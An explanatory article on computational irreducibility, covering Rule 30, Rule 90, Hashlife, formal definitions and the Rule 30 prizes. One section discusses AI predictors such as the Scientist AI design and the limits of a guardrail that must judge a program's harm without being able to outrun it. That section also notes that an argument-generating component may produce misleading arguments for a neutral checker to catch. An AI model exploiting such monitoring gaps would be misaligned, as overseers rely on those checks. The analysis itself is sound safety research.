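# Computational irreducibility and questions answerable only by step-by-step simulation

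## Predicting a process and running it

Some processes are, or appear to be, computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds their later states in substantially fewer steps than the processes themselves take. To learn the state of such a process after a thousand steps, one has to work through the thousand steps. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram, who coined the term, treats the evolution of any system as a computation in which each step takes some effort. He observes that theoretical science has traditionally relied on much of that effort being unnecessary. For example, a formula gives an idealized planet's position at any date, so an astronomer can find its position in the year 3000 without tracing every orbit until then.

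Compound interest is a simpler case. If an account holds $1,000 and earns 5 per cent a year, multiplying by 1.05 thirty times gives the balance after thirty years, $4,321.94. The balance can also be calculated as 1,000 × 1.05³⁰, using repeated squaring to find the power. Squaring 1.05 gives its second power, squaring the result gives the fourth, then the eighth, and so on. Even for a thousand years, this takes about fifteen multiplications instead of a thousand. Such a method is called a shortcut because it finds a later state, or a fact about it, in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes.

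A small change to a process can make a shortcut inexact. If a bank rounds the balance to the nearest cent every year, the compound-interest formula still comes within about 33 cents of the true balance after thirty years, but it no longer guarantees the last digits. Anyone who needs the exact balance must find another shortcut or do the thirty roundings in order.

A process is a state together with a fixed rule that turns each state into the next. The state is a complete description of the system at one moment, including everything the rule needs. For the account, the state is a single number, and for a running computer program, it is the contents of memory and the program's current position in its instructions. A step is one application of the rule. If F is the rule and s is the starting state, the state after one step is F(s), after two steps F(F(s)), and after n steps the result of applying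 F to s n times. Running or simulating the process means computing these states one after another.

### Cellular automata and Rule 30

Much of the research on irreducibility uses cellular automata, because their rules are small enough to write out in full. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once by the same rule, which sets each cell's next value from the present values of the cell and its near neighbours. In the simplest kind, defined in MathWorld's *Elementary Cellular Automaton*, the cells form a line, each cell is either 0 (white) or 1 (black), and its new value depends on itself and the cells to its left and right. Three cells can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram, who introduced the standard numbering of these rules in a 1983 paper, called the automata "elementary" because their rules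 are as simple as possible.

The numbering works as follows. List the eight patterns from 111 down to 000, write the new value of the centre cell under each, and read the eight new values as a binary number. For Rule 30 the list is:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In binary, 00011110 is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30. The table can also be written as one formula: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one is.

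Suppose the first row is white except for a single black cell. Only three patterns in that row contain the black cell: 001, 010 and 100. All three produce a 1, so the second row contains 111. In that row the patterns from left to right are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, and the table turns them into 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. MathWorld's *Rule 30* lists the first rows:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
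```

After a few hundred rows, the left side of the Rule 30 pattern shows some regular structure, and much of the rest looks random. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered a prize for determining whether there is any shortcut to computing its nth entry.

Rule 254 has a table of the same size. It makes a cell black if any of the three cells above it is black, so a single black cell grows into a solid black triangle that gains one cell on each side at every step. After 1,000 steps, the cell 400 places from the centre must be black, because 400 is less than 1,000. The size of a rule is a poor guide to how much work it takes to predict what the rule produces.

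### Work and serial depth

The effort of running a process can be measured in two ways. Work is the total number of elementary operations. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. More processors can share the work, but they do not reduce the serial depth.

Finding the value of one cell of an elementary automaton after 1,000 steps by running it takes 1,000,000 cell updates. The value depends on three cells in the row before, which depend on five cells in the row before that, and so on back to 2,001 cells in the starting row, so the number of updates is 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 1,999. If the start is a single black cell, about half of these updates are unnecessary because everything outside the growing pattern has a known colour, but the number of updates still grows with the square of the number of steps, as Wolfram notes for Rule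 30.

One processor has to perform those updates one at a time. Two thousand processors could update a whole row at once and finish in 1,000 rounds. Adding a million more would save no time, because this method has to compute row 499 before it can compute row 500. Moore gives the general count in *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness*. On a d-dimensional grid, the work of finding one cell t steps ahead grows as t to the power d + 1, while the number of parallel rounds grows only as t. Simulating a thousand steps on a two-dimensional grid therefore takes on the order of a billion updates, but still only 1,000 parallel rounds.

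Adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, nearly the same work as the one-dimensional example, but the serial depth is far smaller. Half a million processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of sums, so the total is ready after 20 rounds.

Serial depth in this sense depends on the method of computing, and a better method may have less of it. Moore points to a class of automata whose rules obey certain algebraic identities, which allow a parallel computer to predict them in time that grows as log t or (log t)² instead of t. For other problems, no such method is known. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that some problems are inherently serial, meaning that no feasible number of processors could reduce their serial depth to a power of the logarithm of the input size.

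The logarithm of n (to base 2) is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, about 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. Growth rates describe how the number of steps in a computation increases as the problem gets larger. When n doubles, a logarithmic number of steps rises by a fixed amount, so adding two million numbers takes 21 rounds instead of the 20 needed for one million. A linear number of steps doubles, one proportional to n² quadruples, and one proportional to n³ grows eightfold. All three are polynomial, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of n. An exponential number of steps, such as 2ⁿ, doubles every time n rises by one. At n = 100, 2ⁿ exceeds 10³⁰, while n² is 10,000. Theorists usually treat polynomial growth as feasible and exponential growth as infeasible, but this is a rough convention because a polynomial with a high power can also be infeasible.

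A question about a process can be much shorter than the run it concerns. "What colour is the centre cell of Rule 30 after ten billion steps?" fits on one line, but a direct simulation takes ten billion steps to answer it. When the number of steps is written in digits, each added zero makes the run ten times as long, so the length of the run grows exponentially with the length of the question.

### Prediction by an AI system

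People might also ask a predictive AI short questions about long processes. Such a system, also called an oracle in the literature, is used only to answer questions, in this case about what will happen. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a design of this type called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the observed data, with an inference machine, which takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer.

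LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is now developing the design. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) list other questions they would like such a system to answer: whether a spacecraft will reach orbit, whether a drug will treat a disease, and whether running a piece of source code will pose a security risk. The last question is about a process in the strict sense, because a program is a fixed rule applied to a state.

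The case for building predictors is that they may be safer than agents, which act in the world to achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, goals and a sufficient range of possible actions. The system they propose is intelligent but is meant to have no goals, and its only actions are stating probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add the condition that the real-world effects of a released prediction may not feed back into the system's training. Under this and other assumptions they prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

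The argument is conditional, concerns a system still under construction, and has acknowledged gaps. Even a system that only answers questions influences the world through the people who act on its answers, and a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. The 2026 proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or harm from honest mistakes a predictor makes because it lacks data or computing power.

Irreducibility bears on that last exclusion, because a predictor could have learned exactly the right rule and still lack the computing power to run it. Bengio and colleagues stress that running a rule can be far harder than knowing it. Perfect play in the board game Go is computationally out of reach, even though the rules fit on a page of code. Deriving the properties of molecules from the short equations of physics takes computationally intensive simulations or large neural networks that approximate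 the result. They propose approximating the computation with a network whose long training phase does most of the computing in advance, so that the finished network can respond quickly.

How well prediction works depends on what the questioner needs. A Go player can do very well with a strong move that is not the perfect one. For the colour of Rule 30's centre cell after some large number of steps, a system could always answer "probability one half". Judging by the nearly equal counts of black and white so far, that answer would be well calibrated (events given a certain probability happen about that often), but it would be useless to anyone who wanted to know the colour.

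How a predictor reaches its answer affects safety as well as accuracy. In the Scientist AI design, an answer can come from one pass through a neural network, which has a fixed number of serial steps, or from a slower procedure that generates intermediate statements and arguments and then weighs them. Fornasiere and colleagues require strict neutrality only from the component that estimates probabilities. The component that generates arguments may sometimes produce misleading ones, because the neutral estimator is expected to catch them. If many important questions need long chains of serial work, more of the computation would have to happen in those generated steps or in outside programs that the system calls, and the system's safety would depend more on the checking.

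A similar difficulty arises when the predictor serves as a guardrail, which estimates the harm a proposed action would cause and blocks the action if the risk is too high. If the action is to run a program, and the only way to learn what the program does is to run it, the guardrail cannot find out faster than the program runs. It would have to simulate the program in isolation, rely on a rough probability of harm, or block the program.

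How serious these difficulties are depends on which questions about the future no system can answer without working step by step, and on how common such questions are among those people would want to ask.

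## What it means for a process to have no shortcut

Wolfram made the argument for irreducibility before *A New Kind of Science*, in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). He starts from the fact that simulating every step always gives a physical system's behaviour. A shorter method, he reasons, has to use more sophisticated computations than the system itself can perform. But people must run that method on a computer, which is also a physical system. If the system they want to predict can itself act as a computer, their method has no advantage over it, and they can learn what the system will do only by simulating it or watching it.

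A system acts as a computer here if it is universal. A universal computer has fixed instructions but can imitate any other computer if it starts in the right state, just as a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory. Some cellular automata are universal, including the elementary automaton Rule 110. Wolfram expects that no physical system can compute more than a universal computer if a finite region of space holds a finite amount of information and information travels at a finite rate.

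*A New Kind of Science* widens the argument with the Principle of Computational Equivalence, the hypothesis that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform computations of equivalent sophistication. A predictor is itself a computation, so under this hypothesis it could outrun a simple process such as Rule 254 but could not systematically outrun processes that are not obviously simple. Wolfram supports the principle with many computer experiments on simple programs but has not proved it.

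Even if the principle is true, it does not imply the conclusion about speed. Two machines have equal computing power if they can compute the same functions given unlimited time, but they can still differ greatly in speed. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives an example with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which read and write symbols one at a time on one or more tapes. To check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, a one-tape machine needs on the order of n² steps, while a two-tape machine needs only on the order of n. Programs on a single machine can differ even more. For example, repeated squaring computes compound interest in far fewer steps than multiplying year by year.

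Universality does imply a weaker result, which Zwirn and Delahaye derive from standard theorems. If somebody could substantially speed up a universal machine for every program and every input, every computable function would have a substantially faster program. But a machine can compute some functions in about n²(log n)² steps that no machine can compute in about n² steps. Any such general speed-up is therefore at most a factor of about (log n)².

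This limit applies to a predictor that must handle all programs, so particular programs can still have shortcuts. For example, someone could start Rule 110 in a state that makes it simulate a computer adding 5 per cent a year to a balance, and a formula would still give the balance for any year without working through the earlier ones. Wolfram's statement that irreducibility occurs whenever a system can act as a computer is therefore too strong if it refers to every run of the system.

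### Problems with the informal definition

The phrase "substantially fewer steps" makes the informal definition of irreducibility too loose for a proof, partly because a better computer or a larger program can always save some steps. For example, the colour of a Rule 30 cell ten steps from now depends on 21 cells in the present row, which can form 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, patterns. A programmer who works out the result for every pattern once can then advance the automaton ten steps at a time and reach row 1,000 in 100 rounds. Larger tables save more, but with any fixed table the number of rounds still grows in proportion to the number of steps. The linear speed-up theorem gives a more general result: for any Turing machine that takes T(n) steps on an input of length n, and any fraction ε, however small, another machine does the same job in εT(n) + n steps. A workable definition therefore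 has to ignore constant factors and compare how fast the number of steps grows.

A lookup table can quickly answer any finite list of questions. Once someone has run Rule 30 for a million steps, a program that stores the million centre colours can return any of them almost immediately. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that for a single answer d, the fastest program is always something like "print d". Irreducibility can therefore only be a property of the whole infinite sequence of states, and the test is whether one program can find the nth state quickly for every n. Even a proof that Rule 30 is irreducible would set no minimum time for answering one particular question, such as the colour of the centre cell after ten billion steps.

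Comparing growth rates also assumes that there is a fastest program to compare with. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another computes it much faster. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) avoids this problem by considering only functions that have a best program, up to a constant factor. He argues that this excludes little, because Blum's functions are artificial and researchers widely believe that natural problems have best programs.

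For cellular automata whose patterns keep growing, the assumption that a best program exists is partly justified. The first n rows contain on the order of n² cells, so any program that lists them all needs at least on the order of n² steps, and plain simulation needs no more than that. But the definition assumes there is also a best program for finding row n alone, which this argument does not show.

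It would be too strict to define irreducibility by requiring every program to pass through exactly the same states as the process. Swapping black and white in Rule 30 gives Rule 135, whose rows are those of Rule 30 with the colours reversed. Running Rule 135 for n steps and reversing the colours of its last row therefore gives row n of Rule 30 without producing any of the earlier rows, but this isn't a shortcut because it still takes n steps. Zwirn and Delahaye give a similar abstract example and conclude that the definition must also cover paths that stay close to the original one.

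They found a requirement about speed alone too weak, because a program might take as long as the process and still reach the answer by an entirely different route. Zwirn later illustrated this with n! = 1 × 2 × … × n. The obvious methods need about n multiplications, but a program can do them in any order, so it need not produce 2!, 3! and 4! along the way.

Measuring the complexity of individual states does not work either. A row's algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, tends to grow with n even for the solid triangle of Rule 254, which is easy to predict. Logical depth, the time this shortest program takes to run, fails for yes-or-no questions because a single 0 or 1 has a short, fast program ("print 1"), however long it took to find out which was correct. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that irreducibility is a property of how the states follow one another.

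### The formal definition

The formal definition applies to a function f, where f(n) is a number that encodes the state after n steps, such as row n of an automaton read as a binary number. The competing programs are Turing machines, each of which must return f(n) for every n it receives. In Zwirn's revised version, the definition has four parts:

1. An enumerating machine computes f(n) by writing f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n), in that order. A plain simulation is an enumerating machine.
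2. An enumerating machine is efficient if no other enumerating machine for f is faster by more than a constant factor.
3. An approximation of an enumerating machine writes other data, r(1) to r(n), from which a fixed second program can quickly recover f(1) to f(n). "Quickly" means that recovering f(i) takes at most a constant multiple of T(i)/i steps, where T(i) is the time the best program needs to compute f(i).
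4. A function is strongly irreducible if every machine that computes it does so through an approximation of this kind, for every n. It is irreducible if this holds for infinitely many n.

The time limit in part 3 is roughly the average time that the best program spends per step of the process. If Rule 30 has no shortcut, T(i) grows as i², so the second program may use on the order of i operations. This is enough to reverse the colours in a row, so running Rule 135 counts as an approximation of running Rule 30. The second program also has time to run the automaton for a few steps and fill in missing rows, so a program that jumps ten rows at a time is an approximation too. The 2011 version allowed less time, which for a growing automaton would be too little to write out a row. Zwirn revised the notion of approximation after Serge Grigorieff read a draft and found a counterexample.

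The weaker property in part 4 covers mixed cases. Suppose f is strongly irreducible, and a function g equals f at odd positions and 1 at even positions. The values of g at even positions are then immediate, while those at odd positions are as hard to find as the values of f.

Zwirn proves from these definitions that if f is strongly irreducible, no machine can compute f(n) faster than an efficient enumerating machine, apart from a constant factor. Because f is strongly irreducible, any machine M that computes it works through an approximation and produces r(1), r(2) and so on. A modified version of M also runs the second program each time it produces one of these values, and writes down the corresponding f(i). This new machine writes f(1) to f(n) in order, so it is an enumerating machine. It runs the second program n times, and each run takes at most about 1/n of the time that M takes, so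 the total time rises by no more than a constant factor. If M were much faster than the efficient enumerating machine, the new machine would be too, which contradicts part 2. When f is irreducible only in the weaker sense, the same limit applies for infinitely many n.

The theorem connects two intuitions about irreducibility by showing that if every program has to follow nearly the same path as the process, no program can save much time. But it assumes that the path is unavoidable, which is hard to establish for an actual process.

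### Whether any process meets the definition

Nobody is known to have proved that any process, natural or artificial, meets the definition. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, describes such a proof as out of reach and the existence of irreducible functions as an open mathematical problem. Such a proof is difficult because it has to cover every possible program, including those nobody has thought of.

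Proposed candidates for irreducibility warrant caution. In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye listed the powers of 2 written in base 10, n!, the nth prime number, a chaotic map with a limited number of digits, Rule 30 and Rule 110. At least two of these are not irreducible. An enumerating machine that lists every power of 2 up to the millionth has to write about 150 billion digits. Repeated squaring reaches the millionth power, which has 301,030 digits, in about 20 squarings. With fast multiplication, the work grows only slightly faster than the number of digits in the answer. By the theorem, a function that allows so large a saving cannot be irreducible. Zwirn's 2013 paper acknowledges that a program for 3ⁿ can skip some of the earlier powers. The nth prime fails similarly, because number theorists can count the primes below a given number without finding each one. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut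 for Rule 30, the standard candidate.

One candidate that Zwirn added in 2013 counts how many of the first n strings in a list belong to a given set. It seems a program must test every string, but it can test them in any order, just as it can multiply the factors of n! in any order. So it is not clear that the program must compute the totals for all smaller n.

A computer with n processors could test all the strings at once and add the results in about log n rounds. The serial depth would then be little more than that of the longest single test, even though the total work is large. Zwirn's definition uses the running time of a single Turing machine, so it measures total work and doesn't show whether extra processors would help.

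### Computational sourcehood

*Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) proposes a stricter property that concerns what a predictor must contain, whatever its speed. The two physicists ask whether a deterministic agent can be the source of its own actions. In their thought experiment, a machine scans a cook's apartment and brain in the evening, and a computer locked in a safe works out what he will make for breakfast. They argue that the cook's freedom depends on whether the computer had to reproduce the thoughts that led to his choice, not on whether it finishes before breakfast.

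A process has computational sourcehood if any universal computer that reproduces its outputs must, for most inputs, go through copies of the process's successive states. Krumm and Müller conjecture that a large class of processes has this property. Textbook universal machines work this way, because they simulate other machines step by step and a simple procedure can read off the simulated state. Wasteful programs can be exceptions. If a program computes a huge prime and then stops without printing anything, a universal machine can recognize the program and stop at once.

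It is hard to define exactly when one machine contains a copy of another's state. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) first tried requiring that some simple program be able to read the copy. One problem is that a machine that only counts its own steps would qualify as a simulation of every process if the reading program may take time proportional to the length of what it reads. The program could read the count t and run the process for t steps itself.

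A universal machine can keep nearly all of its simulated memory encrypted and decrypt only the part it is using. It still simulates every step, but no simple program can read the state.

Krumm and Müller therefore propose that the copy must preserve structure, meaning that nearby states of the process correspond to nearby states of the predictor. The encrypting machine can pass this test, because changing one bit of the simulated memory changes one bit of the encrypted copy. They show that the counter fails the test under a simple measure of closeness, but they have not found a measure that suits every machine. Their later paper does not settle the conjecture either.

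Encryption may also be a problem for Zwirn's definition. Read literally, part 4 covers every machine that computes f, however slow. A slow machine could compute f by running an encrypted simulation, and the second program might then have no quick way to recover the earlier values. That machine would not count as an approximation, so f would not be strongly irreducible even if it had no shortcut. Krumm and Müller's summary of the definition covers only efficient machines, which would exclude this example. They also say it is unclear how many functions satisfy the definition.

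### The strength of a claim of irreducibility

People who call a process irreducible sometimes mean only that nobody knows a shortcut, as is the case for the centre column of Rule 30. Finding a shortcut would make that claim false. A long, unsuccessful search is some evidence that no shortcut exists, but how much depends on how many people have looked and what methods they have tried.

The claim that no shortcut exists for an exact quantity is much stronger, because it covers every possible program. Zwirn's definition is an attempt to make this claim precise. It also matters which quantity the claim is about. When Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, the outermost cells of its pattern are black in every row, because the rule turns both 001 and 100 into 1. Anyone can therefore give their colour after ten billion steps without simulation, even if the centre cell has no shortcut.

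A proof that a system's exact states cannot be predicted by a shortcut would not establish that every quantity of interest lacks one. Wolfram ends the 1985 paper by conceding that simpler computations may answer some questions about irreducible systems. An approximate answer is also enough for some useful questions. Krumm and Müller give the example of a gas planet, whose orbit astronomers can approximate well with Kepler's laws without following any of its molecules.

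## Cellular automata with and without known shortcuts

Rule 90 makes a cell black when exactly one of its left and right neighbours in the row above is black, which is the XOR operation. From a random starting row, its pattern looks about as disordered as that of Rule 30. But the algebra of Rule 90 makes it possible to skip ahead 1,000 steps in six jumps, and nobody knows a comparable method for Rule 30.

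### Rule 90

From a single black cell, the first rows of Rule 90 are:

```
    1
   101
  10001
 1010101
100000001
```

Each step copies a cell's value to the places on its left and right in the next row, and XOR cancels values that arrive in pairs. A cell is therefore black exactly when an odd number of paths lead to it from the starting cell, where a path moves one place left or right at every step. After t steps, a path with k moves to the right ends at offset k − (t − k) = 2k − t from the centre. The number of such paths is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), the number of ways to choose which k of the t moves go right. So the cell at step t and offset 2k − t is black exactly when C(t, k) is odd.

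Binomial coefficients can be huge (C(1000, 500) has 300 digits), but a nineteenth-century theorem by Édouard Lucas makes it possible to find their parity without calculating them. C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. For example, t = 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. The number k = 8 has its only 1 in the eights place, where 1,000 also has a 1, so the cell 984 places left of the centre is black. The number k = 16 has its only 1 in the sixteens place, where 1,000 has a 0, so the cell 968 places left of the centre is white. Each answer requires comparing ten binary digits, and after a million steps it would require comparing only twenty.

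That formula covers only one starting row, but Rule 90 also allows jumps from any row. If five neighbouring cells have the values a, b, c, d and e, then after one step the second cell is a XOR c and the fourth is c XOR e. After two steps the middle cell is the XOR of those two values, which is a XOR e because c cancels. Two steps of Rule 90 therefore equal one step of the same rule applied to cells two places away. Repeating the argument gives a four-step rule that uses cells four places away, and so on. After 2ᵐ steps, a cell is the XOR of the starting values of the two cells at distance 2ᵐ.

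A thousand steps then take six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps. A single cell in the final row depends on two cells before the sixth jump, four before the fifth, and so on back to 2⁶ = 64 cells in the starting row. Combining those 64 cells takes 63 XOR operations, compared with a million cell updates in a direct simulation.

Moore's *Quasi-Linear Cellular Automata* shows that, for every rule based on this kind of addition, the work needed to find one cell's value after t steps grows only in proportion to t, and the parallel time in proportion to log t. The worst cases are values of t such as 1,023, whose binary digits are all 1s, because the answer then depends on 1,024 starting cells and a program has to read them all.

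Such shortcuts can be hard to detect by eye. Rowland notes in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* that people easily see the nested triangles Rule 90 produces from one black cell. They see no overall structure when it starts from a general row, although the shortcut still exists.

Both methods for Rule 90 rely on superposition, meaning that the pattern from two black cells is the XOR of the patterns that each cell would produce alone. Rule 30 lacks this property. Its new cell is p + q + r + qr modulo 2, where p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which has shortcuts much like those of Rule 90. The product breaks superposition at the first step. Two adjacent black cells would each produce 111 alone, and the XOR of those rows, offset by one place, is 1001, but Rule 30 produces 1101 from the pair.

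A rule without ordinary superposition can still have a shortcut. Moore found such rules for which the work of predicting a cell t steps ahead grows more slowly than t², in some cases as t log t. These rules have other algebraic regularities that make this possible, and nobody has found a comparable regularity in Rule 30.

### The Rule 30 prizes

Wolfram's 2019 prizes concern the centre column of the Rule 30 pattern that grows from one black cell. The three problems are worth $10,000 each, according to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest*.

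Problem 1 is whether the centre column stays non-periodic forever. No repetition appears in the first billion steps, but it could begin later. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that at most one column of the pattern can ever become periodic. The argument is simplest for neighbouring columns. Rearranging the rule gives left = new XOR (centre OR right), so two neighbouring columns determine every column to their left. If both repeated every p steps from row T onwards, every column to their left would too. But a column more than T + p places left of the centre stays white until the edge of the pattern reaches it and turns it black. By then it has been white for a whole period after row T, so if it were periodic it would have to stay white. The argument needs two periodic columns, so it cannot settle the question for the centre column alone.

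Condrey (2026) shows in the preprint *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that if the starting row has at least one black cell but only finitely many, no column ever becomes permanently white or permanently black. Suppose the centre column is always white. The right half of the starting row then allows only one possible left half. Unless the whole row is white, this left half ends in an endless alternation of black and white cells, which would require infinitely many black cells. In Rule 90, by contrast, two black cells, one on each side of a white centre, keep that centre white forever. The preprint leaves open whether a column in Rule 30 can eventually repeat with any longer period, such as by alternating between black and white.

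Problem 2 is whether black and white cells are equally common in the long run. Among the first billion entries, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones, a difference of 50,076. A billion tosses of a fair coin would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. But no finite count can establish the limit. If the starting row is random, it is easy to prove that all sequences of colours are equally common in a column, but this is an average over starting rows and does not cover the particular case of a single black cell.

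Problem 3 is whether finding the nth entry takes effort at least proportional to n. Wolfram suspects it does. His formal version is slightly stricter than the one in words because it also rules out methods whose effort is proportional to n.

For the ten-billionth entry, n has only 34 binary digits, but direct simulation takes on the order of 10²⁰ updates because the number of updates grows as n². A shortcut as good as the one for Rule 90 would need only a few dozen operations, and existing proofs of minimum effort are far from ruling one out. Wolfram lists even proving a minimum of order log n, roughly the time it takes to read the digits of n, as an open question. Reading every digit might not be necessary, because if the column eventually alternated between black and white, the last binary digit of a large n would be enough to determine the entry.

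*Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) describes a general method that does slightly better than n². It uses a look-up table like the ten-step one for Rule 30, but the number of steps the table covers, k, grows with n. The time needed to build the table grows exponentially with k, so the best k is proportional to log n, which reduces the total to order n²/log n. This gain is hard to realize in practice. Natal and Al-saadi estimate that a table for 27 steps at a time would fill 4.5 petabytes and take about 60 years to overtake an ordinary optimized program.

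This method works for every one-dimensional automaton, so it uses no special feature of Rule 30. The speedup grows with n, so it is more than the constant factor that Zwirn's definition of irreducibility ignores. But the speedup may not hold for the Turing machines in that definition, because Natal and Al-saadi count a look-up in a very large table as a single step.

At least two papers claim to have solved prize problems. In *Rule 30: Solving the Chaos*, Das (2022) presents what he calls an analytical solution to Problem 1, and *Rule 30 Resolved* (2026) claims a much broader resolution based on an "energetic framework". But Condrey described Problem 1 as open in September 2026, and the prize committee does not appear to have awarded any prize by early October.

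### Order at the edges of Rule 30

Parts of the Rule 30 pattern do have shortcuts. After 2, 4 and 8 steps, the right-hand end of the row is 001, 0001 and 000001. Each is a black cell with white cells to its left, like the starting row, so the pattern begins again near that edge. Rowland proved that this happens whenever the number of steps is a power of two. The stretch that matches the starting row grows very slowly in Rule 30, reaching only 93 cells after 2⁴⁰ (more than a trillion) steps, whereas in Rule 90 it covers nearly the whole row.

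The restarts occur because every diagonal parallel to the right edge repeats, with a period that is a power of two. For a diagonal near the edge, a short formula can replace the simulation. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives one for the eighth diagonal, whose cell after n steps is C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16) modulo 2. For n = 1,000, only the second coefficient is odd, by Lucas's theorem, so the cell is black.

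These formulas help little with the centre column. After n steps, the centre cell lies on diagonal n + 1, and the diagonals' periods grow much faster than n. After 93 steps, it lies on a diagonal whose period is at least 2⁴¹ steps, or about two trillion. The formulas also become very long. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives 105 terms for the 20th diagonal and 64,939 for the 44th, although some terms can be combined. The centre cell lies on the 44th diagonal after 43 steps, and computing its value by direct simulation takes fewer than 2,000 cell updates.

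On the left, each diagonal becomes periodic after an irregular stretch, and the periods are much shorter, with none of the first 40 exceeding 8. Wolfram found an apparent boundary between this ordered region and the disorder to its right. Over the first 100,000 steps, the boundary moved left by an average of about 0.252 cells per step, while the edge of the pattern moves one cell per step. If that continues, about three quarters of the left half is ordered. A program could copy those cells instead of calculating them, but this would save only a fixed fraction of the work. Nobody has proved that the boundary will never move back across the centre.

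### Hashlife

A program can also exploit repetition without knowing in advance where it will occur. The best-known example is Hashlife, which Bill Gosper published in 1984 for John Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life runs on a square grid of live and dead cells, each with eight neighbours. As Quanta Magazine's *Math's 'Game of Life' Reveals Long-Sought Repeating Patterns* (2024) explains, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell survives if it has two or three.

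Influence in the Game of Life spreads by at most one cell per step. A square block 2ᵏ cells wide therefore determines the state of its central square, half as wide, 2ᵏ⁻² steps later. A 4 × 4 block determines its central 2 × 2 square one step later, and a 1,024 × 1,024 block determines its central 512 × 512 square 256 steps later.

Hashlife stores each distinct block once, together with the future of its centre. If the same block appears again, at any place or time, the program looks up the answer. For a new block, it goes through these steps:

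1. It divides the block into nine overlapping blocks, each half as wide.
2. It finds the future centre of each one, using stored results where it can.
3. It assembles these nine centres into four overlapping blocks and finds their future centres in the same way.
4. It joins the four results into the future centre of the original block.

The second and third steps each advance the pattern by half the required time. A highly regular pattern contains few distinct blocks of any size, so doubling the length of the leap adds only a little work. Forty doublings give a leap of about a trillion steps.

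Disordered patterns rarely repeat large blocks. There are 65,536 possible 4 × 4 blocks, so many of them recur in a long run, but there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible 8 × 8 blocks. Without repetition, Hashlife can be slower than direct simulation. Directly simulating a block twice as wide for twice as long takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many cell updates, whereas Hashlife has to solve 9 + 4 = 13 smaller problems.

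Wolfram expects stored results to speed up Rule 30 very little because all blocks of cells seem to appear about equally often. A billion-step run contains about 10¹⁸ cells, while a row of 64 cells has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns. If these patterns are equally common, most of those that appear will occur only once.

A random starting row makes this kind of storage almost useless for Rule 90 too. Every later row is also random, so long blocks rarely recur. The six jumps still work because they depend on the rule's algebra, not on repeated blocks.

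### Appearance and failed searches as evidence

A complicated appearance is therefore not evidence of irreducibility. Wolfram gives another example, a cellular automaton in which each row contains the digits of a power of 3 in base 6. The pattern looks complex, but repeated squaring provides a shortcut.

A failed search for a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists, because a search can find only the kinds of shortcut it is designed to detect. Wolfram has tried neural networks and many statistical tests on the centre column of Rule 30 without finding any usable regularity. This counts against shortcuts that would leave a statistical trace, but an algebraic shortcut may leave none. Rule 90, for example, has an algebraic shortcut that leaves no such trace when the rule starts from a random row.

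Long-standing assumptions about what a calculation requires can also be wrong. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to calculate the nth digit of π without calculating all the earlier ones, which mathematicians had assumed was impossible. His method still takes effort at least proportional to n, so distant digits still require a lot of computation.

Rowland proposes a test that depends less on appearance. For rules that, like Rule 30, can be run sideways, he conjectures that the pattern is irreducible exactly when the sequence of restored lengths after successive powers of two is irreducible. In his examples, these lengths grow exponentially for rules with shortcuts and roughly linearly for rules that seem to have none. The test correctly classifies Rule 90 as reducible, even from general starting rows. But Rowland often judged by eye which of the other rules were irreducible, so their agreement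 with the test is limited evidence that they have no shortcuts.

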